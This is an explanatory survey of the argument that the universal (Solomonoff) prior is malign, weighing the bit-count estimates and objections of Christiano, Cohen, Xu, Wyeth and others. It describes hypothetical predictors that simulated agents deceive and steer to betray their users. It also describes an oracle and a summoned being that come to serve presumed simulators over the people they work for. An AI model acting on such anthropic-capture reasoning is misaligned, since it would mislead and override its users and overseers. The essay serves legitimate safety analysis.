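The least certain number is the 8 bytes for the starting pattern. The smallest Game of Life pattern that grows forever has ten cells, and in a variant called HighLife, a twelve-cell pattern copies itself. Neither fact shows that intelligence would evolve from any of the 2⁶⁴ patterns that fit in the square. Christiano is just as speculative in expecting that a *Turing machine* needs only two to four internal states to compute a universe hospitable to life. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a table of rules. Even if the starting pattern needed 800 bytes, a hundred times what Xu allows, the whole program would still be shorter than a page of English.

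Short programs in Xu's python^10 pass their work to ordinary Python, so they would bypass any safety feature that only python^10 had. Xu worries that a universe described by a short program could fill the same role as Python, and that its inhabitants could alter the simulation our predictions run through.

### Christiano's story

In Christiano's 2021 story, the agents are our descendants. They spread through the universe, complete their physics and discover that a Turing machine with 22 states computes all of it. By then they have simulated astronomical numbers of civilisations, and they know that perhaps one in a million of these uses Turing machines to define simplicity. They see Turing machines as a product of how computer science happens to develop in some places. So they take the shortness of their physics in this particular form as a clue that their world may be something a civilisation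 came up with while defining a universal prior.

The agents devote a tiny part of their resources to this possibility, which could still mean a billion billion years of work. They study which civilisations use such priors, what decisions depend on them and how the predictors receive their data. Then they choose cases where the prior favours their own universe and they want to change the decision. For the typist, they would prepare a record of the million real keystrokes followed by the name of the program they want launched.

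Finally, they write this record wherever a program that computes their universe might read it. They run extreme physics experiments that would push the underlying machine into a rare state, build enormous structures and set up vast numbers of cameras, but they never find out whether any of this works.

Xu describes a channel that people could, in principle, control today. A program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100 onward, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. We could produce any sequence we liked by moving the iron. This program is far too long to have much weight, but agents who understood their own physics could look for channels with shorter descriptions. In the Game of Life, they might try to control cells close to the ones that were alive at the start.

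### Whether agents would want to do this

The universal prior doesn't depend on how long a program runs, but agents inside the program must use their own resources to compute. An early critic of Christiano's post argued that the agents would need to simulate all kinds of universes, find the important decisions in them and analyse their own physics, all to gain very little influence over someone else's beliefs. They might prefer to use their computers for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

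Xu replies that much of this computation needs to be done only once, while the number of worlds to influence is large, and that some universes would have computing power to spare. Christiano adds that agents can simulate a world once and send the results through many channels. He concedes that the universal prior might be harmless after conditioning on real data if exact details of history make predictions much better and simulating them takes a great deal of computation. But he doubts that this matters, because very large universes would still have enough computing power for the simulation, and some of their inhabitants might care about small universes.

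He also suggested that agents could give up less by acting only with some probability. A civilisation that makes the attempt with a 1% chance gives up 1% as much on average, and its program loses only about seven bits. Cohen objected that if $100 is too much for a pair of shoes, a 1% chance of buying them is no better, because the chance of getting the shoes falls along with the expected price. Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to weight. Malign hypotheses with 1,000 times the weight of the true one control 99.9% of the prediction, and if they halve their weight by flipping a coin to decide whether to act, they still control 99.8%. This reply works only if malign hypotheses already far outweigh the true one, so it can't help to show that they do.

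Agents also need to believe that someone will use the prior. Xu considers the possibility that every civilisation recognises the danger and refuses to base decisions on the prior, which would leave nothing to influence. nostalgebraist made a related point about agents who are trying to work out which program computes their own universe. If they decide to deceive others in that position, others who reason the same way will probably deceive them, so they would all do better to refrain. This restraint depends on everyone seeing the problem in time, and Xu imagines a civilisation with so much computing power that it starts acting on a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone thinks of it.

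Cohen thought a deliberate error would be suicidal for the agents. If they exist only because someone runs their program for its predictions, a false prediction gives that person a reason to stop. Christiano replied that nobody runs all these programs. He had in mind systems that reason about what the universal prior contains, as a mathematician reasons about an infinite set, so there would be no simulation to stop.

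But this makes it harder to explain why the agents would act to influence someone who merely imagines them. Christiano acknowledged that what they decide must correlate closely enough with what that person concludes about them, and that the argument fails if no agents reason this way. He thought the argument was most robust if the user simulates the early history of a civilisation to check whether it commits to such a plan. The commitment then affects the user's beliefs in the ordinary causal way.

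Cohen eventually quantified the motive, allowing about 15 bits for agents deciding to send predictions at all and 5 more for deciding to betray the user rather than keep predicting well in order to survive. The total of 20 bits corresponds to about one civilisation in a million, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible.

### Whether rival agents would cancel one another out

If many civilisations try to steer the same decision, as many may push in one direction as in the other. Each could foresee this and give up.

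Xu has several replies. A program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of the weight, so one civilisation may outweigh all the others. Civilisations with different values may also care about different decisions. And if 100 equally simple civilisations do want to control the same decision, each can try with a probability of 1%. If they draw lots independently, exactly one acts about 37% of the time, none acts another 37% of the time, and two or more collide in the remaining 26%. A shared lottery would work better, but independent draws still leave a fair chance of unopposed influence.

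Christiano expects rivals to go further and make bargains early in their history, so that they use only the resources they need to keep joint control. They can't talk to one another, so each would have to predict what the others would agree to and keep its own side of the deal, an arrangement called *acausal trade*. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* lists this coordination among the obstacles to the argument. An agent in a computable universe cannot compute the universal prior, which may make it hard for such agents to reason about one another.

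Even perfect cancellation would not make the predictor accurate. Suppose malign hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, split evenly between those that predict y with certainty and those that predict n. The mixture gives y a probability of about 50% even if the typist presses it nine times in ten. Cancellation removes the agents' reason to interfere, so it protects the user only if the agents foresee it and don't interfere.

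### Channels that are out of reach or too fast

Most of our universe is so far away that we could never affect it, even at the speed of light. A simple rule for reading bits from it would therefore probably read from a place we can't affect. Agents can also evolve too late to control much of the output. In the Game of Life, for example, a simple rule could read one cell from the first tick onwards, but agents evolve much later. Cohen thought that most simple machines containing agents would have this problem, and allowed about 18 bits for a machine that waits before starting its output.

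The plain explanation has the same difficulty, because a program that predicts the typist by simulating our universe also has to start at a particular time and read a particular keyboard, and very few simple reading rules do that. Any trouble agents have with simple channels therefore counts against them only to the extent that the keyboard is easier to describe than a channel they can control.

A long wait can take few bits to specify, since some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Alternatively, a program could watch a location and start its output when a certain pattern appears there. The agents could then take as long as they liked to produce the pattern, provided it didn't appear by accident first. In random data, a pattern of *k* bits turns up about once every 2^*k* positions, so to stay silent for 10³⁰ random ticks a program needs a pattern of about 100 bits. A much shorter pattern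 is enough if the cell normally stays dead. Wyeth therefore has a point in suspecting that agents have to evolve fairly early, because a late starting time can take too many bits to specify.

Another simple rule might read a cell at every tick, much faster than anyone in the Game of Life could simulate Earth. Xu replies that the agents could finish the simulation beforehand, store the results and broadcast them at full speed. If their physics still prevented them from changing a cell at will at every tick, they would use the simplest channel they could control, and their program would be longer by the extra bits needed to specify that channel.

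### Whether agents could know which channel counts

Cohen's main objection is that agents have no evidence about where to write. In his version of the argument, a Turing machine computes a universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which it never reads. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the agents living there could discover every law of their own physics by experiment without learning anything about the output tape or the rule for writing to it.

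He gives the example of a machine with ten states that reads one binary symbol from each of three tapes. Its table has 10 × 2³ = 80 entries, and each entry may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. This gives 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, or about 10³⁸, all equally likely. Every rule has a counterpart that swaps 0 and 1, so agents who want the next bit to be 1 have no reason to prefer any action, such as building a giant beacon, to any other.

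The agents might infer only that their universe has matched somebody's data so far. But in that case, Cohen argued, the output probably depends on complicated features of their world, because a simpler machine could have reproduced a simple part of it. To steer the output, they would then have to change things that matter to everyone around them. The best plan he could think of for himself was to live in a way that would convince any observers that virtue is rewarded.

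Christiano's answer to the problem of swapped bits is that the agents don't need to know which output rule is right, because the predictor's data eliminate the rules under which their message fails. Suppose the predictor has seen 0110 and the agents want it to predict 1 next, so they broadcast 01101. A program that reads the signal as intended outputs 01101. The program with the swapped rule outputs 10010, which is wrong from the first bit, so it has no weight by the time of the decision. The programs that read this signal and still fit the data therefore predict 1, as the agents wanted.

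He also pointed out that none of the rules in Cohen's small table would read the pixels of a camera. Whatever the physics, a program that outputs one particular camera's recordings needs many more states to find that camera and decode its data. So the relevant comparison is between larger programs that read some camera and larger programs that read something the agents control. Nearly all such programs output garbage, which the agents can ignore. The agents only need a larger share of the rest than the camera has.

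They can also use many channels at once, such as storing the sequence in huge numbers of places, arranging clumps of matter the size of stars, or sending out light of unprecedented energy. In a Game of Life universe, a camera's recordings would be spread across the shifting cells that make up a moving hard drive. Agents could put the same bits in a single cell, one after another, where a much shorter rule could extract them. Christiano acknowledged that an old camera has the advantages of coming earlier in history and having fewer other interesting things around it, but he thought both were small.

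Cohen conceded that agents who write a string somewhere make it slightly more likely to appear in the output, because the output has a fairly simple relationship to their world. But he still expected their control to be very imprecise. He estimated that singling out agents who guess a channel correctly and control it would take about 40 bits, and later lowered this to 25. By his own estimate, then, satisfying the fourth premise takes many bits but is not impossible. How much 25 or 40 bits matters depends on how many bits the plain explanation uses to locate the keyboard.

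### Agents who cannot compute the prior

nostalgebraist questioned whether agents could study the people who use the prior at all. The universal prior is uncomputable and the agents live inside a computation, so they can't run the prior themselves or simulate anyone who really does. If the users live in a universe where uncomputable operations are possible, the agents can't simulate that universe. If the users have some computable approximation, the agents can simulate them, but Christiano's argument was about the exact prior. According to nostalgebraist, the agents can influence the exact prior but can't work out what influence they would want, and they can study an approximation but may have no influence over it.

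One way to approximate the prior is to run the first *N* programs for *N* steps each, then increase *N*. The estimated weights approach the true ones from below, but nobody can compute how close they are at any stage. Agents who studied an early stage might therefore learn little about the exact prior.

The agents face another problem if the approximation includes their own program. When they simulate the user's universe, they also simulate a machine that runs a copy of their own universe, which eventually contains another such simulation. Every layer has irrelevant galaxies to compute, so each copy runs more slowly than the universe that contains it. Suppose the agents' universe takes 1,000 ticks to advance the copy by one, and the user's program reads the output channel at tick one billion. The agents won't see this happen until their own tick one trillion, long after they could have changed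 the output.

nostalgebraist also argued that nobody would choose anything like the universal prior for practical work. People want answers soon, so a useful predictor would favour programs that run fast. The agents' program has to compute an entire universe, wait for life to evolve and let it develop advanced science before it can make its first good prediction. A predictor that favoured speed would give such a program very little weight.

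All three objections come from a more general doubt that one candidate in a search can steer the whole search. If a candidate could predict the search, the search would be unnecessary, because one could get the result from that candidate directly. So the argument requires a gap between what it takes to run a predictor and what it takes to understand it well enough to influence it. nostalgebraist had never seen anyone show that this gap exists.

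A commenter replied that such gaps are common. An expert who advises a government alongside nine others can guess which signals officials trust and where the other experts are weak, and can use this knowledge without having a copy of the government. Somebody objected that the other nine could do the same, but more skilful experts would still do better in that competition. Chess programs also have to predict an opponent who is predicting them, and they can play quite well even if they assume that all moves beyond a certain depth are random.

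nostalgebraist answered that a small error doesn't always have a small effect. The layer of air next to an aeroplane wing is very thin, but a calculation that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. A chain of approximations inside approximations might behave in the same way, with the errors at each level changing what happens at the next. The commenter agreed that this was the crux, but thought that small errors would probably stay small.

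Self-reference can also leave the agents with nothing useful to send. If they can read a prediction of their own behaviour and then do the opposite, no definite prediction can be right. A random prediction can be consistent with what they do, but it may be no more informative than a coin flip. But in some cases a prediction still helps. If agents have 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions and only two are consistent with being predicted, knowing which two narrows the choice by 99 bits.

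In the typist example, the agents can avoid most of these difficulties because they don't need to run the predictor. They only need the million keystrokes, which they can get by simulating the typist's world. Wherever the predictor affects that world, they can assume it predicted the next keystroke correctly, since it has been right every time. Their simulation then contains no uncomputable step and no copy of themselves, so they can finish it before a channel with a late starting time begins. The shortcut is less reliable if the predictor made early mistakes that changed later events, because the agents would have to work out what those mistakes were. It also doesn't let them work out exactly how much weight their program has, but they can try to steer the predictions without knowing that.

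The objection about speed is harder to answer for a predictor that runs programs. But a predictor can also give weight to a hypothesis without computing all its consequences, as physicists do with theories whose equations they can't solve exactly. Kosoy argued in the discussion below Xu's post that a capable system wouldn't need to simulate the agents' universe, because it could reason about what kinds of agents simple universes tend to produce and what they would do. The agents' long history would then require almost no extra computation. But the agents would have to anticipate how such a system reasons about them in order to influence it, and the typist shortcut doesn't help them do that.

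## Whether the simulator explanation is simpler than the plain one

Even if agents in a simple universe can do everything Christiano describes, they control the typist's next keystroke only if their program has enough weight. The universal prior weighs programs by length alone, so the argument depends on comparing the lengths of two programs. One computes our universe and reads the typist's keyboard. The other computes a different universe, in which agents broadcast the same keystrokes.

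### What each program has to specify

| | Plain explanation | Simulator hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A universe | Our physics and starting conditions | The other universe's physics and starting conditions |
| Where to read | A *location rule* that finds this keyboard and decodes its keystrokes | An output channel that the agents control |
| Which data | Nothing more, since the keyboard settles it | The typist's keystrokes, out of all the sequences the agents might send |

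The bottom row, which is easy to overlook, concerns agents who don't know which predictor will read their output. They must either pick a sequence at random or send different sequences through different channels. If they divide their effort equally between 1,024 sequences, singling out the one that matches the typist takes ten more bits.

A program that is *k* bits shorter than another has 2^*k* times its weight, and it keeps this advantage up to the critical keystroke if both predict equally well. If these two programs were the only ones left, the weights would be:

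| Length of the simulator program | Malign weight : true weight | Malign share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 1 : 1,024 | 0.1% |
| Equal | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 3 bits shorter | 8 : 1 | 88.9% |
| 10 bits shorter | 1,024 : 1 | 99.9% |
| 30 bits shorter | about a billion : 1 | 99.9999999% |

In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano gave a rough limit for safety methods in which a system holds back when plausible hypotheses disagree. Such methods stop working once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the true hypothesis can be at most about 30 bits longer than the malign ones, a difference of less than four characters of ordinary program text. Kosoy thought the gap would be astronomical in an ordinary learner, because malign hypotheses need far fewer bits to specify where the observations are made.

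### The anthropic update

Nobody knows how long either program is, but invented numbers can show what the comparison depends on. Suppose the plain program takes 700 bits, of which 400 describe our physics and 300 locate the keyboard. Suppose also that the agents' universe and output channel take 128 bits, as Xu estimated using the Game of Life. That is far fewer than 700, but those 128 bits don't yet determine which data the agents send.

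If the agents drew sequences at random from the universal prior, they would pick the typist's keystrokes with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, which is the weight the plain program already gives them. Specifying that choice would take 700 bits, bringing the simulator explanation to 828 bits. It would therefore be 128 bits longer than the plain explanation, because it must also describe the agents' universe and channel.

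The agents do better if they leave out data that don't matter to them. Most places in a universe, such as the inside of a star, produce data that nobody will use to decide anything. Suppose that data behind important decisions make up only 2⁻²⁰⁰ of the weight of plain explanations. Agents who send only data of this kind are 2²⁰⁰ times as likely to send the typist's keystrokes, so picking out the keystrokes takes 500 bits instead of 700. The simulator program is then 628 bits long, 72 fewer than the plain one.

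This gain is the *anthropic update*, the extra weight a hypothesis gets by concentrating on observers who use the prior for decisions worth influencing. The simulator hypothesis is shorter than the plain one whenever the update saves more bits than are needed to specify the agents' universe, their channel and their willingness to act. No predictor can beat the universal prior on all possible data, so the agents give up accuracy everywhere else in exchange. For example, they don't need to predict data from a universe without life.

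Xu roughly estimated two parts of the saving. Agents have most influence over people whose version of the prior, meaning their choice of programming language, gives the agents' universe a very short description. Xu guessed that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, which corresponds to 20 to 30 bits. Xu also guessed that one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing, which adds another 10 bits. The total is 30 to 40 bits, or a factor of a billion to a trillion.

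In the example, a saving of 40 bits would bring the simulator program down to 788 bits, which is still 88 longer than the plain one. Most of the saving needed would have to come from ignoring lifeless universes and places where nobody decides anything, and Xu didn't estimate how much that would save. In another discussion, Christiano suggested that agents save about 50 bits if one sequence in a quadrillion is worth influencing, though he offered this only as an illustration.

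Xu gave a much larger figure for the information that distinguishes our situation. Most programs don't compute universes, most universes have no observers, and few observers ever make an important decision with this prior. Xu thought the observations behind such a decision would contain at least a megabyte of such information, so any program that could still explain them would be at least that long. Specifying a universe with agents would take only a tiny part of that length, and the rest could specify agents who care about this particular decision.

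But a program can be much shorter than the megabyte of observations it produces. A program that computes our universe also produces the history of computer science, the invention of the prior and the decision, without describing any of them separately. If the plain program takes 700 bits, the agents have 700 bits to work with, not eight million. Xu acknowledged that the estimate might have the reasoning backwards.

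One reader of Xu's post complained that people who make arguments of this kind never estimate both how many short programs contain would-be manipulators and how many contain people who use the prior to make decisions. Users of the prior could exist only in universes that allow huge computations, so the two groups might even live in the same universes. The counts also affect the manipulators' motives. If users of the prior are very rare, ignoring everyone else saves many bits, but there are few decisions to influence.

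### Why a later betrayal need not make a program longer

Xu discusses an objection called "malign implies complex". According to this objection, any program that predicts the first *N* bits correctly and then starts to cheat would be shorter without the instruction to cheat, so honest predictors should always outweigh malign ones.

This is right about programs like Copy, because picking out one keystroke from roughly a million takes about 20 bits. In the toy example, Copy started with a third of Habit's weight, but under the universal prior those 20 bits would reduce that to about a millionth.

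The agents' plan needs no such instruction, as Xu argued, because it results from running their universe. Similarly, a short chess program that searches all possible continuations may sacrifice its queen on move 30, although that move is not written in its code. A programmer who wanted an honest version of the agents' universe would have to add something to stop the agents from cheating, which would make the program longer.

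Christiano expected some civilisations to keep predicting accurately forever, so it takes a few bits to pick out a universe whose inhabitants cheat. The number of bits depends on how common the plan to cheat is among civilisations, not on how complicated the plan is or how late it takes effect.

Another version of the objection is that a shorter program could select the same important data as the agents do without containing any agents.

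### Selecting the important data without agents

Cohen and Hutter's main reply to Christiano, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), concerns this question. They compare three explanations for a record of human actions. In the plain explanation, a program describes how our world works and where in it the data come from. In Christiano's version, a program describes intelligent beings who pick an important, exploitable world at random and broadcast data from it. The third explanation falls between these two. Its program picks such a world at random and outputs data from it directly, without describing the beings.

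The direct program gets the whole anthropic update. In the example, it too needs only 500 bits to single out the typist's keystrokes among important data. Both programs include those 500 bits, so only the remaining bits affect their relative weight. The agents' universe and channel take 128 bits. If a definition of "data behind an important decision" takes 100 bits, the direct program has 2²⁸ (about 270 million) times as much weight. It contains no agents who could betray the user, so its predictions remain accurate at the critical moment.

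Cohen and Hutter argue that the direct program should be shorter because intelligence alone wouldn't make the beings behave as Christiano describes. The beings must also be willing to act despite the resources it takes, the likelihood that their effort is futile, and their inability ever to check whether it worked. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with beings were simpler, we should also believe that some such beings have been feeding us everything we have observed in our lives. That shows how strange Christiano's conclusion is, but someone who accepts his argument might accept this too.

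Cohen and Hutter also think Christiano made a mistake at the start of his argument. He had pointed out that the plain explanation needs many bits to locate the camera or keyboard, so a rival explanation could be shorter. Cohen and Hutter argue that the beings have just as much difficulty, because they also have to pick the right location when they choose what to broadcast.

They are right that the agents still have to pick out the location. The location accounts for some of the 700 bits the agents would need if they chose at random among all data. But the agents consider only important places. Christiano had remarked in an earlier discussion that a camera some robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, just more important. Having fewer places to choose from gives the agents an advantage over the plain explanation, but not over the direct program, which considers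 the same places.

Christiano had already considered a rival of this kind in his 2016 post. He answered that a prior is hard to specify within itself. To pick out the right data, the direct program has to recognise someone who is using the universal prior, which requires a description of the programming language behind the prior. An interpreter for a simple language, written in that same language, is usually far longer than the shortest programs that compute a whole universe. The agents' program doesn't need to contain an interpreter, because its inhabitants invent computer science and work out for themselves what a universal prior is.

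The direct program could instead refer to whatever prior the people in a computed universe use. Christiano thought it would have to do this, since specifying one particular language would take too many bits. But then it needs a rule for recognising people, predictions and important decisions in the states of a simulated physics. He doubted such a rule would be shorter than one for reading some feature that a universe's inhabitants can control.

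Cohen answered in 2021 that the agents face the same overhead, because an advanced civilisation can only exist in a universe whose physics allows general computation. He argued that universes that organise themselves into simple computations should then be at least as common as those that organise themselves into life, and he thought selecting important data was a fairly simple computation. He accepted that intuitions about this could reasonably differ.

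The universal prior measures a program's length in machine instructions, so the direct program isn't necessarily simpler just because "a random important world" is a shorter phrase than "beings who simulate a random important world". No machine has a short instruction for "important", and evolution might be the shortest way to produce something that understands the word. Cohen and Hutter don't count the instructions for either program, so their argument makes the direct program a serious rival but doesn't show that it has more weight.

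### Cohen's estimates

Cohen tried to count the bits in 2021, in a comment thread where he and Christiano debated Cohen's response to Christiano's post. The numbers are his alone. He was 50% confident that each point estimate would end up within the range he gave if he spent an hour thinking and writing about it.

| What the program needs | Point estimate (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
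| The output has not begun before they can act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly which output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to send important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to betray the user | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total with agents** | **96** | |
| **The same selection of data, programmed directly** | **30** | 18–100 |

Both totals leave out the bits needed to pick out the typist's data from other important data, since these are the same in either case. By the point estimates, the direct program is 66 bits shorter and so has about 7 × 10¹⁹ times the weight, which would make malign hypotheses negligible. With his later figure of 25 bits instead of 40, the difference is 51 bits, still a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁵.

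The ranges are wide enough that either program could be shorter. At one extreme, the low ends of the first five rows add up to 47 bits and the high end for the direct program is 100, so the malign program would be 53 bits shorter. At the other extreme, the malign program would take 277 bits and the direct program 18. Cohen considered the ranges fairly correlated, so combining the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, but even moderate changes in several rows could reverse the result.

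Christiano objected to how Cohen had divided up the program. The direct program searches many possible universes for important predictions, so Christiano thought it should be compared with a malign program that also searches many universes, looking for some conspicuous pattern that a civilisation could build as a beacon. This search would replace the first three rows of the table, which together take 76 bits. The malign program would then find civilisations that had built beacons, instead of describing one particular universe and relying on its inhabitants to guess the right channel.

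Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits. His very preliminary guess was that the two searches differed in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits. He also pointed out that a program looking for beacons needs a rule for choosing between or combining several beacons, and another for turning a physical structure into a string of bits.

Cohen's remaining numbers show how much this change could matter. If both searches take 30 bits, the malign program needs another 20 for the agents' two decisions and has about a millionth of the direct program's weight. If the search for beacons takes only 15 bits, the malign program takes 35 bits in total against the direct program's 30, and has 1/32 of its weight. Christiano added that a search for something built on purpose largely finds civilisations that have already decided to send data. If that saves 15 bits, the malign program would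 take 20 bits against 30 and have about 1,000 times the direct program's weight.

The two never agreed on an estimate. Christiano thought the comparison between what a sophisticated civilisation can control and what a camera happens to record hugely favoured the civilisation. He was less sure whether civilisations would want to try.

### Predictoria and Adversaria

Cohen and Christiano mostly compared different ways of selecting important data. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* returns to comparing the simulator explanation with the plain one, using two simple imaginary universes, Predictoria and Adversaria. Someone in Predictoria wants to make predictions with the universal prior. The inhabitants of Adversaria simulate Predictoria and want to influence what happens there.

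Wyeth quotes an argument by Wei Dai that the two explanations could be almost equally long. Suppose both universes have the same laws of physics, *P*, but different starting conditions. Write *K*(*x*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *x*, and *K*(*x* | *y*) for the length when the program can also use *y*. The two explanations then have the lengths

$$K(P)+K(\text{start}_{\text{Predictoria}}\mid P)+K(\text{place}_{\text{real}}\mid\ldots)$$

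$$K(P)+K(\text{start}_{\text{Adversaria}}\mid P)+K(\text{place}_{\text{simulation}}\mid\ldots)$$

The first term is the same in both. The second line has no term for Adversaria's technology, because that technology develops from the starting conditions. If the starting conditions and the place each take about the same number of bits to specify in both universes, a single simulation has about as much weight as the real Predictoria.

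But Adversaria could contain a trillion simulations. Suppose each universe has 2³⁰⁰ places, so naming any one of them takes 300 bits. Only one place in the first universe contains the real predictor, while a trillion places in the second contain a copy. Together, the copies have a trillion times the weight of the original, an advantage of about 40 bits. Wei Dai allows that most civilisations may never become like Adversaria. If only one in a million does, the advantage falls by about 20 bits, and the copies still have a million times the weight of the original.

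This calculation assumes that a place in a simulation is as easy to specify as a place in the real Predictoria. The simulations may exist only very late in Adversaria's history, and a late time can take many bits to specify. Forty extra bits would cancel the advantage. The calculation also assumes that Adversaria's inhabitants simulate Predictoria a trillion times rather than a trillion different universes once each. They would have to choose Predictoria, and the anthropic update is supposed to make that choice specifiable in few bits.

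Wyeth at first rejected the malign prior argument because Adversaria's inhabitants also have to pick out one planet in Predictoria. He changed his mind because those inhabitants would care only about decision makers. A plain explanation has to specify that the observations come from a sensor on a robot or attached to a brain, rather than from a dust cloud. In the simulator explanation, the inhabitants' goals already determine most of this. The comparison then depends on whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to specify than the part of the location rule that picks out an intelligent observer.

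Wyeth couldn't tell which is longer, but he argued that the location rule can't be much longer. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so a program that computes Adversaria needs few extra bits to extract a description of intelligence from it. A plain explanation could also compute Adversaria, extract that description, and use it to find the predictor in our universe. It would then be longer than the simulator hypothesis by roughly the number of bits needed for the extraction. So Adversaria can't have the astronomical advantage that Kosoy expected, but it could still have a large one, because ten extra bits reduce an explanation's prior weight by a factor of about a thousand.

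Wyeth lists further conditions that have to hold:

- Adversaria must be simple, and intelligence must evolve there. If the program already contained a description of intelligence, it could use it to point to the predictor in Predictoria and leave out Adversaria altogether.
- Evolution must be fairly quick, a condition that the researcher Abram Demski pointed out to Wyeth. Wyeth found that simple ways around it tend to require building intelligence in from the start.
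- The inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they can never causally affect, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They also need a lot of spare computing power and may have to coordinate with rivals.
- Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple. Otherwise Adversaria's inhabitants would have to run far more simulations before any of them matched it.
- The predictor in Predictoria must be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

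None of these conditions rules out the argument, but together they weaken it. If four independent conditions each held in only one simple universe in a thousand, the combined penalty would be about 40 bits, enough to cancel the advantage of a trillion copies. Wyeth concluded that Adversaria doesn't drastically outweigh the alternatives even if every condition holds.

### How the comparison changes over time

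Simulator hypotheses lose weight each time a likely moment for an intervention passes without one, so Wyeth expects them to eventually lose their influence.

Wei Dai had suggested that the simulators could avoid this by stopping each simulation some time after the intervention and using the computers to start a new one from an undisturbed copy of Predictoria. There would then always be plenty of simulations that match everything observed so far and still have an intervention to come. He concluded that their combined weight need not fall relative to the real Predictoria's.

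Wei Dai's method can't maintain the ratio forever. The program that points to each new simulation in Adversaria was on the predictor's list of hypotheses from the start, with a fixed prior weight. All the prior weights add up to at most one, so even with endlessly many simulations, the total weight of those whose interventions are still to come must eventually shrink towards zero, while the true hypothesis keeps its prior weight. This argument doesn't limit how slowly the total shrinks, so the method could still maintain the ratio for a very long time.

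A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* drew a similar conclusion from the predictor's error bound. If the predictor receives enough data before anyone relies on it, agents in its hypotheses must lose their influence. But the amount of data needed depends on an uncomputable constant, so nobody could know when it was safe to rely on the predictor. The reviewer also noted that the bound assumes a computable process produces the data. An exact universal predictor is uncomputable, so this assumption can fail when its predictions affect the data it receives next, as they would if the system launched whichever program it predicted the typist would name.

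## Whether believing such a hypothesis is a mistake

If simulations of a predictor's situation vastly outnumber real instances of it, the predictor may be right to think it is in a simulation. The comparison of program lengths instead treats the simulator hypothesis as a false belief that gets too much weight. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth began by assuming that the universal prior weights hypotheses correctly. On that assumption, if the prior gives the simulator hypothesis serious weight, people should too, and the simulators' influence is not an attack.

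### An honest oracle and a war

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines a superintelligent oracle, a system that only answers questions and always tries to predict what people will observe. In his scenario, a neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. People ask the oracle how likely it is that the President, ten years later, will approve of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely it is if they give in.

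Ordinary considerations favour war, because humans would almost certainly win and the demands are unjust. But the oracle also considers whether it is in a simulation. Simulating an oracle and its observations takes little compute if the planets and people behind them aren't simulated too. If some civilisation does this for important moments, there could be millions of simulated oracles for every real one. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, possibly one run to influence real oracles. Real oracles can't tell themselves apart from simulated ones, so they expect to see whatever the simulated ones see. This is *anthropic capture*, in which a predictor comes to believe that it is in a simulation and its predictions then follow the simulators' wishes.

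Human values seem unusual to the oracle, and the aliens' values seem more common among civilisations, so it expects the simulators to favour the aliens. It expects them to show it a President who disapproves if it recommends war and one who approves if it recommends surrender. It therefore answers honestly that the President is more likely to approve if it recommends surrender.

This answer depends on how many of the oracle's copies are in simulations whose makers interfere, and on how strongly those makers favour one side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real President would be 90% likely to approve of war and 20% likely to approve of surrender, and that 60% of the simulators who interfere side with the aliens and the rest with the humans. The oracle then favours surrender only if more than about 78% of its copies are in simulations whose makers interfere. If the simulators favour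 the aliens by only 51 to 49, the threshold rises to about 97%. So to favour surrender, the oracle has to think both that it is in a simulation and that most such simulations exist to influence it.

In the comments, Matolcsi called the general argument that we are probably in a simulation "pretty strong", but had little confidence in this further assumption. One commenter objected that the oracle could learn nothing about the simulators' values from being in a simulation, since almost any values would give someone a reason to run one. Matolcsi expected a superintelligence to learn at least a little about those values, which would be enough. He also thought that all simulators would want people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators in general value and then serves those values.

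None of this requires a universal prior. Matolcsi brings it in only for an infinite universe, where there are infinitely many real and simulated oracles and their numbers can't be compared without a weighting rule such as the universal prior. In his version the simulators gain weight by running many simulations, while in Christiano's a single simulation in an easily described place may be enough. Matolcsi regards questions about whether civilisations arise in tiny Turing machines as distractions, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. A commenter agreed that this was the right generalisation but still rejected the argument, because neither version rests on a reliable calculation.

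### The farmer and the milkmaid

After the surrender, a poor farmer on the border asks the oracle why anyone would simulate his life in such detail if they only wanted to influence oracles. The oracle replies that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. The farmer knows he exists, so he can rule out a simulation containing only an oracle. The oracle has received just one sentence from him, which a simulator could easily have supplied.

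Kosoy finds the same disagreement in Christiano's argument. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she described an AI that becomes practically certain it is in a simulation. Its user sees the same evidence from a different position and should not share that certainty. The anthropic update convinces the AI, because the simulator hypothesis explains why its observations are those of a powerful machine.

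The economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior and know each other's probability for some event must give it the same probability. His theorem doesn't rule out such a disagreement between the AI and the user because, as Kosoy pointed out, they don't start from the same prior. Each has a prior over their own observations.

Her review of Xu's post illustrates this with a story. Wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to repair their cosmos. The being works out the laws of their world. The simulation hypothesis explains little about those laws, but it does explain why the being is the one the wizards summoned rather than a milkmaid in a nearby village. The being ends up serving the simulators. A commenter asked why Kosoy, also a clever reasoner, would not be persuaded in the same way if she studied the matter long enough. She replied that how convincing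 the hypothesis is depends on who considers it, and that simulators would have little reason to target a milkmaid.

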